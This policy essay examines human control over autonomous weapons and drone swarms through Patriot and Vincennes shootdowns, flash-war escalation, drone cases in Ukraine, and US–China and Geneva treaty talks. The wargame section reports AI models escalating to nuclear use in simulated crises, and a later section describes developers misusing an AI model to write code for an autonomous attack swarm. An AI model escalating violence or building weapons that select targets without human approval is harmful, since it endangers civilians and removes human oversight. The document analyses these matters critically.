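The earlier workload example allowed twenty seconds to examine each target. To have that long for each of eight drones, defenders would have to detect them more than six kilometres away, which is hard when they fly low behind trees and buildings. The supervisor of an attacking swarm can get more time by ordering the drones to circle while someone checks the targets, as long as the batteries last and nobody shoots the drones down.

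### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq its main job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reports that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and that none of the missiles did any damage. Patriots also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

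The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the jet's transponder, which should have answered a coded "friend or foe" query, had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. As the jet began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The operators saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them, sent the query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did.

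The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, so they had a poor picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The British board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq had.

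The crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But if the Tornado had been a missile, waiting could have killed them. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", and that nobody faced discipline.

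Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, counts this among three friendly-fire incidents in twelve Patriot engagements. Patriots fired in the other eleven and hit allied aircraft in two.

The second shootdown, about a week after the F-16 incident, is more instructive for swarms because commanders had just added a human check. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an Army psychologist who has worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, describes what happened. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before any shot. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer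 at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But with the batteries in automatic mode, standby was all that had prevented the system from firing, and the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18, and the missile shot it down, killing the pilot.

A person took the decisive step without knowing it was decisive. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had followed their training.

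The Defense Science Board blamed identification equipment that had already performed poorly in exercises, weak links between air-defence units, and a largely automatic operating method. That method suits a heavy missile attack, but in this war there were about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and nine enemy missiles, so nearly everything on the screens was friendly. With some 60 Patriot units watching that many flights, even a very rare error was likely to happen. The board recommended giving operators more control.

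Hawley doubts this is enough. The general in charge of Army air defence had asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very bad at this kind of supervision, and that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. *Machine Failing* puts more emphasis on procurement, where contractors heard from operators only when the design was almost finished. The two explanations are compatible, since better screens and better training would each have helped crews make better use of a minute.

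### The USS Vincennes, 1988

A person on the American cruiser Vincennes wrongly decided to fire on Iran Air Flight 655. The ship carried the Aegis defence system, which operates within limits the captain sets. At 09:43 on 3 July 1988, the ship opened fire on Iranian speedboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Four minutes later, Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used.

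*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history, describes how the errors accumulated. An operator picked up a military identification signal, most likely from an F-14 fighter on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner. A sailor checked the civilian timetable but did not find the flight, partly because the control room was dark, the time zones differed and the plane was 27 minutes late. Then a gun jammed, and the captain, William Rogers, turned the ship so sharply that loose objects flew across the room. The crew sent ten radio warnings, seven of them on a military frequency, and got no reply. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's radar showed it climbing. When it was about ten miles away, Rogers gave the order to fire, and two missiles killed all 290 people on board.

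Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire after learning of the possible threat, according to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). He made the decision 20 to 30 seconds after the first report that the aircraft was descending.

Nobody has fully explained that report. In Cox's account, the computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American jet descending towards a carrier. When Rogers asked about the old number, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. *Machine Failing* considers this possible but also mentions that the crew may have misread falling distance as falling altitude. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work it out by comparing readings. An engineer who had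 served on ships in the Vietnam War had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this.

The investigation found that Aegis had collected accurate data and that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he received. In his endorsement, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that the altitude report had been decisive, and stressed that the aircraft was unidentified, silent and heading for a ship in the middle of a fight. Under new rules issued after an attack on the frigate USS Stark, captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. But Cox reports that other officers thought Rogers's aggressive handling of the ship had put him in that position.

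David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft with a less advanced radar. He noticed that it was climbing steadily and not emitting a fighter's radar signals, and concluded that it was an airliner. He did not pass this on because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information. Lack of time therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though Carlson was not also fighting speedboats, as the Vincennes was.

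Aegis had correct data, but it could not identify types of aircraft. If it had been allowed to decide, under a rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings and came within ten miles, it would have destroyed the airliner too.

Such mistakes still happen. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reports that friendly fire brought down three American F-15s over Kuwait in March, and that early accounts differed on whether a Patriot or a fighter shot them down. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that a US F-16 pilot ejected on 4 December because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Neither article establishes whether automation played a part.

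### Runaway escalation

The Tornado and the airliner did not shoot back. When two automated forces face each other, a mistake by one can set off the other, and the exchange may grow before anyone understands it. Analysts call this a flash war. It might go as follows, with two countries patrolling a disputed strait with armed drones that may return fire:

1. One side's software mistakes a close pass for an attack, and a drone fires.
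2. The other side's drones respond by attacking the drone that fired and the one beside it.
3. The first side's software registers two new attacks and answers each with two more.
4. By the time officers look at their screens, each headquarters has a long record of enemy attacks and no clear record of how they began.

If every attack provokes two more and each round takes five seconds, the two sides will have made 1,023 attacks after ten rounds, or 50 seconds. If every attack provokes only half an attack on average, the exchange ends after about two attacks in total. Whether the fighting grows therefore depends on the rules for returning fire, and whether a person can step in before it has grown depends on the speed of each round. Ammunition also limits the number of attacks. Two swarms of a hundred single-use drones each can make at most 200 attacks in total, though their governments would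 then have to decide whether they were at war.

The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another so quickly that American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall. Regulators then updated the rules that halt the whole market after a steep decline (Defense One, 2015). They also introduced halts for individual shares, which the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law sees as a promising model for military AI.

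The way stock exchanges halt trading is hard to copy in war because an exchange can stop everyone at once. Trades pass through its computers, traders have accepted its rules, and it can cancel some trades afterwards. Two enemies have no such authority above them. Neither would let an outsider turn off its weapons, and each would fear that the other might keep firing after its own side had stopped. Scharre argued in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields lack the fail-safes of stock markets.

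A country can still give its own forces a circuit breaker, which pauses their attacks automatically. Its drones might stop attacking after ten strikes until an officer restarts them, but continue to shoot down anything that flies at them. If the enemy's software only retaliates, one such breaker is enough to end an accidental exchange, because the enemy's drones soon have no attacks left to retaliate against. It works much less well against an enemy who intends to attack, because that enemy could trigger the pause with cheap decoys and then strike. Defense One proposes a human as the circuit breaker. A person is too slow to interrupt five-second rounds but could decide whether to resume attacks after an automatic pause.

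Leaders who want to stop escalating may struggle to show it. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, argues that a crisis run at machine speed would filter out subtle signals, such as holding fire to show restraint. He acknowledges that his argument is mostly deductive, because there is little evidence on how nuclear crises escalate.

### Evidence from wargames

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American research institute RAND, draws on a wargame with AI and autonomous systems on the battlefield. Players could choose how autonomously their systems operated, and they used the settings to signal resolve. The speed of the systems led to escalation that nobody intended. This is direct evidence for the worry, but a single exploratory game can't show how often the same thing would happen in a real crisis. The signalling may be more worrying,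 because a player who switches to automatic to look determined also gives up some of the time needed to back down.

In newer games, AI models take the place of the players. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, cite the researcher Kenneth Payne, who found that such models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulations. League and Dawson, who work at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, set up a crisis between two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute, and played three versions a few times each:

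| Version | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Both sides set their own aims | No war, though there were nuclear demonstrations |
| One side also received new tactical nuclear weapons | No war and no demonstrations |
| That side received an explicit aim, to settle the dispute on its own terms | Nuclear use |

League and Dawson suspect that the goal caused the escalation, more than any aggressive tendency in the models. But their models could also write their moves freely, while Payne's chose from a menu, and League and Dawson admit that a few runs cannot show which difference mattered. Running one model a thousand times would not settle this either, because every run would share the same bias. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, separately varying the goals and whether moves are written freely or chosen from a menu.

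Their games proceeded in turns, so they did not measure the effects of speed. But if a goal alone can push a system to escalate when it is under no time pressure, slowing a swarm down will not make a badly written order safe. The evidence for flash wars still consists of one RAND game and a good deal of plausible reasoning.

### Forced and chosen speed

Defenders often cannot choose how fast they act, because they must intercept a missile before it arrives. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that a person in the process adds delay and makes an interception less likely. Hawley criticizes the Patriot but accepts that defending against a large salvo of ballistic missiles requires a high level of automation, because operators who insisted on checking everything would be overwhelmed.

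Even so, crews sometimes hurry more than the threat requires. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide and had been trained to engage early. Narrower criteria, a working link to headquarters or a second identification code could have helped them decide correctly in that time.

An attacker usually chooses when to strike. A fuel depot will still be there in an hour, so an officer can examine it before the drones set off. Some attacks are urgent, such as one on a missile launcher that will drive away in five minutes. A swarm may also have to strike all at once to get past air defences, and drones that circle while waiting for permission are easier to shoot down. But the officer can often approve the targets before the drones begin their final run, which takes only seconds.

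The difference suggests a practical rule for swarms. Software could shoot down incoming drones without approval, but a human would have to approve any strike on the people or vehicles that launched them. Shooting down a drone kills nobody on board, though debris can fall on people below. Striking the launch site probably kills someone and invites retaliation, so requiring approval there also interrupts the sequence that leads to a flash war. The rule depends on software that can tell a drone from a crewed aircraft, and the Patriot's software failed at a similar task when it classified the Tornado as a missile.

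### Whether slowing down means losing

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre says pressure from rivals could make armies give up such a rule. If one side hands its decisions to machines that decide faster but badly, others may feel they have to speed up to keep pace. The US National Security Commission on AI had similar fears in 2021. *Assessing the Dangers* (Klare, 2023) says the commission urged the armed forces to be ready for military AI by 2025, but also warned of unintended escalation, to which it devoted four of its report's 756 pages.

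The slower side loses when both sides are shooting at each other's drones at close range. If one side's software fires in half a second and the other waits 20 seconds for a person, the second side will lose its drones. Speed matters much less in a planned attack. If drones take 40 minutes to reach their target, a 20-second check lengthens the operation by less than 1 per cent. Delay becomes a serious problem when targets queue for review and some drive away, though more reviewers can shorten the queue.

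Speed also has drawbacks that the claim leaves out. After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force let Patriots fire only with its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this in effect took them out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for anyone to ask. No more missiles came, so the new rule harmed nobody. But an army that had relied on fast, automatic fire lost most of the benefit of that speed after two mistakes, and a slower method that its allies trusted might have kept more of its defences working.

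Jamming is a better military argument for automating attacks than speed, because nobody can approve a strike over a jammed link, however slowly the battle is moving. An army that insists on human approval must then let some targets go. That may be tolerable for a lorry that will be on the same road tomorrow, but much less so for a radar guiding missiles at the army's aircraft.

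## What combat use shows about human control

Most of the evidence on autonomous weapons in combat comes from the war in Ukraine, which has tested the case for automating attacks under jamming more than any other war. The table lists grades for the best-known cases.

| Case | Quality of the evidence | Coordination among the drones | What people decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near Bakhmut, 2024 | Weak: one drone maker's account | None reported | The area, and that the drones could attack anything in it |
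| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Fairly good: wreckage and code, mostly from Ukrainian officials | Probably none | Which petrol station to attack |
| Gaza, May 2021 | Good that the drones flew, poor on how they worked | Claimed but not explained | Unclear |
| Libya, 2020 | Weak: a short passage in a UN report | None reported | Unclear |
| Ukrainian swarm software, by 2025 | Fair: its maker and an officer who used it | Yes, in small groups | Where to search, and permission to attack |

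None of the five cases is a documented use of a fully autonomous armed swarm. The evidence that drones coordinated is clearest in the one case where a person is known to have authorised the attack, and nobody has shown that they coordinated in the two cases where software most clearly chose the final target.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He described a single test, around mid-2024, in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in "Terminator mode", with no link to a pilot and no video feed. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We just launch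 it and we know everything will be dead." Piloted drones sent afterwards to check found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

People chose the area and time of the attack. They also set the drones to destroy anything in that area, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The software chose which objects to attack, and nobody could call the drones back.

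Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) calls the ten drones a small swarm, as does *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), by the international lawyer Castellanos-Jankiewicz. Neither mentions the drones exchanging data or dividing targets among themselves. They may have done so, since Kokhanovskyy's remark about having no connection seems to concern only the link to the pilot. But on present evidence, these were ten autonomous drones launched together, which is not enough to make them a swarm.

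The evidence that the autonomous drones killed anyone is thin. The published accounts all go back to Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not confirmed the test. The piloted drones arrived after the deaths, and because shells and ordinary drones kill people on that front every day, finding a body does not establish the cause of death. Kokhanovskyy also has a reason to want the story believed. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), he wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomous targeting, and he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step. But he was admitting to something those rules currently forbid, and it would be odd to invent that in front of his own country's officials.

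If the account is true, ten drones hit only two soldiers and a truck, and nobody has said what happened to the other drones. One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown that keeping people in the loop works better. Either that or the Ukrainian ban would explain why the test was not repeated.

The broad instruction is a bigger problem for human control than the missing video link. The law of war protects soldiers who are surrendering. In May 2023, also near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier signalled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up, and its pilots led him to their lines. Drones that attack everything they see would have killed him. By Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a commander who wanted to spare surrendering soldiers would not have been in control of those drones.

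### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times reported in August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone without an operator.

Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) presents evidence that the drone was fully autonomous. It was one of about six flying together, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Wreckage of drones of this type contained cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for communicating with an operator. One minicomputer was unencrypted, and Ukrainian experts found terrain images on it that could keep the drone on course, and code showing what kinds of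 target it was trained to recognise.

According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators directed the drone to a particular petrol station. The software was supposed to find propane tanks on the final stretch and steer into them, but the drone failed to get round a building and exploded short of the target.

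This evidence is much better than the evidence from Bakhmut, because investigators could examine physical objects and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own. But most of it came from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in how the world sees a Russian attack. The reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, and their article does not show the one that killed the three people. The claim that this drone was autonomous therefore rests on the officials' findings and on its similarity to the others.

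"Fully autonomous" may also be a misleading description, because people chose the site to attack. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) treats the strike as a new step in autonomy because armies had previously used AI in the final stage of strikes that people planned, but people planned this one too. The software only had to find the tanks at a single site, whereas the drones near Bakhmut could attack anything in an area. If the station counts as the target and the tanks as the point to aim at, the drone might even qualify as semi-autonomous under the US directive. Its most unusual feature was that nobody could watch the attack or stop it.

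The three people died because the drone did not clear a building, so better target recognition would not have saved them. Even a flawless flight would have been dangerous, because it would have set off propane tanks at a petrol station in a city. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths, given that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But the operators also selected a place where people stop to buy fuel, which was the most dangerous decision in the attack.

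A pilot with a video link could have seen people there and steered the drone away, but only if he wanted to. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone pilots had deliberately attacked civilians in and around the city of Kherson, often while watching them on screen.

The six drones were probably not a swarm either. Without radio, they could not have exchanged messages. Each could in principle have followed its neighbours by camera, as in emergent coordination, but nobody has reported any sign of it.

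### Swarm software from Russian freelancers

Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites the Guardian's September coverage of an Anthropic report for the Zaporizhzhia deaths. The report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes Russian developers who used the company's AI model Claude to write software for attack drones, but it does not mention the strike.

It describes a small group, probably freelancers, who began work in mid-May 2026 on a swarm of single-use attack drones. Their design included a memory shared by all the drones and coordination software meant to keep working if some were lost. A small language model on board would choose between attacking, observing and returning to base. It could select targets, including people, and order detonation without human approval. The group trained its recognition software on Ukrainian combat footage, sorted objects into "enemy" and "friendly",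 and put Russian systems on a do-not-attack list.

As designed, this is a fully autonomous armed swarm. It matches the definition more closely than any of the other cases, but it is also the furthest from combat. The developers ran the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, and Anthropic reports no flight. They claimed to have Russian state funding, which Anthropic could not verify. Anthropic saw the group's work directly, so its evidence on the design is good, but it also has reason to show that its monitoring catches such users.

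The design does not match the Zaporizhzhia drones, because a shared memory needs some link between drones and these sent no radio signals. Ukraine says Russia began testing autonomous drones over the city in May, the month the group started, but that is only a coincidence of dates.

### Gaza and Libya

Israel reportedly used a drone swarm in Gaza in May 2021, which many accounts call the first use of a swarm in combat. Israeli media and New Scientist described small drones that searched for Hamas fighters and rocket launchers, and AI that combined their data. The reports are credible that soldiers used several drones together, but they do not explain how the drones divided the work or whether a soldier approved each strike. If the drones only found targets for other weapons, as some accounts suggest for part of the fighting, the people firing those weapons may have had as much control as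 in any other air campaign.

The Libyan case became famous because of a few sentences in a March 2021 report by a UN panel of experts. The panel described how forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops in 2020. It listed the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge, among the weapons used, and wrote that such systems were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. News outlets soon ran headlines announcing the first killing by an autonomous drone.

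The panel did not state that a Kargu-2 killed anyone, or that one was flying in autonomous mode when it attacked. The manufacturer's chief executive said that the drone cannot attack until an operator presses a button. He had a commercial interest in saying so, and pressing a button at launch would be very different from pressing it after seeing the target. The case shows that an army probably had a weapon that could select targets, but not whether anyone let it do so.

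### How Ukrainian swarms work

The best account of working swarm software is a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report on Swarmer, a Ukrainian company. It described groups of typically three drones, one that scouts and two that carry small bombs. An operator gives them an area to search for an enemy position and permission to attack it. The scout plots the route, and the drones' software determines which of them drops its bombs and when. An officer whose unit used the system said that others had flown eight drones together, and the company had tested 25.

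These drones do coordinate, but the groups are far smaller than the swarms of thousands that worry Kallenborn. With three drones over one trench, a person can consider the attack as a whole, so even Article 36's demand for judgment in each attack looks achievable. The account comes from the maker and a customer, and neither gave a rate of wrongful strikes.

Most drones with AI in this war use a simpler system, in which a pilot picks a target on the screen and the software follows it for the last part of the flight, even if the video link fails. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* gives the example of the Tyuvik, a light Russian attack drone that strikes by itself after its operators have chosen the target. Its developers announced serial production in May 2025. Ukraine has a similar programme, in which a new AI centre is steering drones onto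 targets in their final seconds of flight, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russo-Ukrainian war, day 1583*.

Software can also serve as a backup. Ukraine said the drones that hit Russian aircraft at their bases in June 2025 used AI to find and strike their targets when they lost signal, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. A bomber parked on a military airfield is close to the ideal target for an order fixed before launch.

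### What pushes people out

Drones that need no communications link avoid jamming, and they also help pilots survive. Russia formed a unit called Rubicon to find and attack Ukrainian drone operators, according to RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, wanted operators to be able to fly battlefield drones from any city in the country, with autonomy introduced later. Remote control keeps a person in charge and moves that person to safety, but it depends on a longer communications link, which gives the enemy more to disrupt. It may therefore increase the demand for autonomy.

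Armies are also short of skilled pilots. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* reports that automatic tracking especially helps inexperienced pilots, though its figure for the improvement is third-hand. Higher hit rates are plausible because software does the hardest part of the flight, but a fair measurement would have to compare similar crews attacking similar targets under similar jamming.

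In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, the Ukrainian drone specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov calls a captured Russian drone that can find and attack targets by itself "our future threat". In July 2026, after leaving office as defence minister, Fedorov said that Ukraine has been running its own tests of systems that choose targets in occupied Crimea. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from them. Fedorov expects the war to lead eventually to battles between autonomous drones, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*.

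Armies can counter jamming without making drones autonomous. Both sides fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands that radio jamming cannot affect, so the pilot stays in control until impact. But the cable can snag or break, and each drone still needs its own pilot, so these drones do not ease the pilot shortage that also pushes armies towards autonomy.

### Why soldiers keep a person involved

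Wasted drones are a practical reason. Defenders can put out dummy vehicles, a countermeasure that the Ukrainian site LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) discusses (the title means "The development can no longer be stopped"). Software may also attack a tank that burnt out last month. A made-up example shows how much this can matter:

| Who picks the target | Drones out of 100 that get through jamming | Drones that hit a real target |
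| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot, who flies all the way | 50 | 50 |
| Pilot, after which software flies the last stretch | 70 | 70 |
| Software | 80 | 56 |

The example assumes that pilots always recognise decoys and wrecks, while software attacks them 30 per cent of the time. Under these assumptions, full autonomy gets the most drones through but destroys fewer targets than the shared method. Better recognition by the software would change the result, and so would jamming that cuts the link before a pilot can see any target. But the middle row explains why both armies have put so much effort into the last stretch of the flight. Automating the flying may provide most of the benefit while a pilot still chooses the target.

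Friendly fire is harder to avoid in Ukraine than in many wars because both armies drive Soviet-designed tanks, use captured vehicles and fly the same commercial drones. A list of friendly equipment, like the one in the Russian freelancers' software, does not help when the enemy uses the same model. An officer can keep his troops out of an area during an attack, but every nearby unit has to know to stay out, which is hard to ensure when the front line is made up of small, scattered positions that shift.

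Soldiers also have little basis for trusting a weapon that gives them no record of its decisions. After the Bakhmut test, the team could count what was destroyed but could not find out why the software had chosen it, or what else it had nearly attacked. Without such records, an army also cannot answer an accusation of unlawful killing. Castellanos-Jankiewicz warned diplomats who were about to discuss a treaty that nobody can verify what such drones detected. This seems slightly overstated, because the computer in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage showed what that drone was built to attack. But most of the drones that survive intact failed to explode and so killed nobody. The record is also skewed because manufacturers publicise successes and governments publicise the enemy's atrocities, while neither has much reason to report flights on which software chose a wrong target and nobody noticed. An error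 rate calculated from these cases would therefore not show how often the software chooses wrong targets.

The last restraint is law, and sources differ on what Ukraine's rule prohibits. Ukrainian drones routinely use AI in the final stage of an attack, so Small Wars Journal cannot be quite right in describing the rule as a ban on such use. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban, on fully autonomous targeting of people in that stage, and reports that officials have been talking with defence companies about loosening it. The government that wrote the rule can change it, and has a reason to, because it is fighting an enemy whose drones already fly without antennas.

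## What governments have agreed and whether it could be checked

Ukraine can drop its own rule on autonomous targeting whenever the rule becomes too great a burden, but a promise to other governments is harder to drop, at least if they would notice. China and the United States have made one written promise about nuclear weapons, and an American official has described a broader one about military decisions. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons or swarms of them.

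### What Washington and Beijing have promised

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a wider agreement to the broadcaster CNBC.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing at least two different promises. He first said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Later he said both sides agreed that no "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

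Taken literally, the first version would require a person in every engagement, while the second requires one only at the start of a large operation. An officer who sends 10,000 drones to find their own targets would satisfy the second version, and it might not apply to a captain who sends forty.

| Meeting | What the leaders agreed | Where it is recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lima, November 2024 | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' published accounts; not binding |
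| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents, and faster work on military crisis communications | Statements from both governments |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's interview |

Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks included the Shenzhen agreement on military decisions. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), but that phrase could cover almost anything. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

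The September measures are more modest but more concrete. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two countries also planned a memorandum on preventing military crises. A working channel could help officers find out whether a drone attack was ordered or accidental, but only after the attack.

### Why the nuclear promise was easier to make

The 2024 promise did not require either government to give up anything it wanted. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, wrote for the Arms Control Association in September 2025 that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal procedures for deciding on nuclear use. Both governments also have a selfish reason to keep the promise, because a mistaken launch by a machine could bring retaliation against their own country.

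With drones, armies mostly have the opposite incentive, because an army that insists on human approval can hit fewer targets when its communications are jammed. The United States also wants to dominate autonomous weapons, and vowed to do so in Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

The nuclear promise is also narrow. In a 2022 UN working paper, Britain, France and the United States promised to keep human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The 2024 Lima wording covers only the decision itself. If AI mistook a falling rocket body for a missile, a president could order a launch in response without breaking the Lima promise. Shanahan adds that a draft American declaration on military AI included the broader wording, but the published version does not mention nuclear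 weapons.

Governments have not defined the terms either. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found broad agreement on keeping human control of nuclear decisions but no clear list of the actions this covers. One government may take human control to mean a person in the loop, and another a person on the loop. In China, the phrase "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to software and applications, whereas in the United States it includes the infrastructure for warning, planning and directing forces, so the two countries could accept the same sentence and apply it to different equipment.

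### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments are more willing to vote for rules on autonomous weapons than to accept them. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that the disarmament writer Magnus Løvold sees as evidence of broad support for controls. But only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI earlier that year signed the summit's declaration, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*.

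The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held its review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Mexico, Brazil, Panama, Austria, Ireland, Belgium and New Zealand led the push for a binding treaty and wanted a draft in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed a slower timetable, with fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news site Jurist.

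The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Russia held up the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms. A year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, it had voted against a UN resolution on military AI because it saw a risk of moving towards global governance of the technology, though it had supported a similar resolution in 2024.

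*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. Løvold favours a treaty, and his account of the closed sessions relies partly on what delegates told him. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

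An expert group will work on that instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol, and any party, including Russia or the United States, can block that. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". That seems generous, since two more years of talks may produce only voluntary guidance. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere without the consensus rule, but it would bind only the countries that joined.

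Existing law already requires attackers to spare civilians whatever weapon they use, which gives some support to the claim that it is enough. But it does not settle how long or how widely a swarm may search before its strikes no longer count as one attack. A new treaty could settle this, though the current draft does not.

### Whether the draft would permit a swarm

*Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December from the convention's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, sets out possible terms. The group revised the draft before adopting a report in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes that report as significantly watered down. The December draft therefore indicates what states were considering, but it is not an agreed treaty.

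The draft's central requirement is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft doesn't define that phrase but lists measures to achieve it. States should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the "number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously" (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems). A limit on autonomous engagements makes sense only if some are allowed, so the draft would probably permit a swarm launched within set limits.

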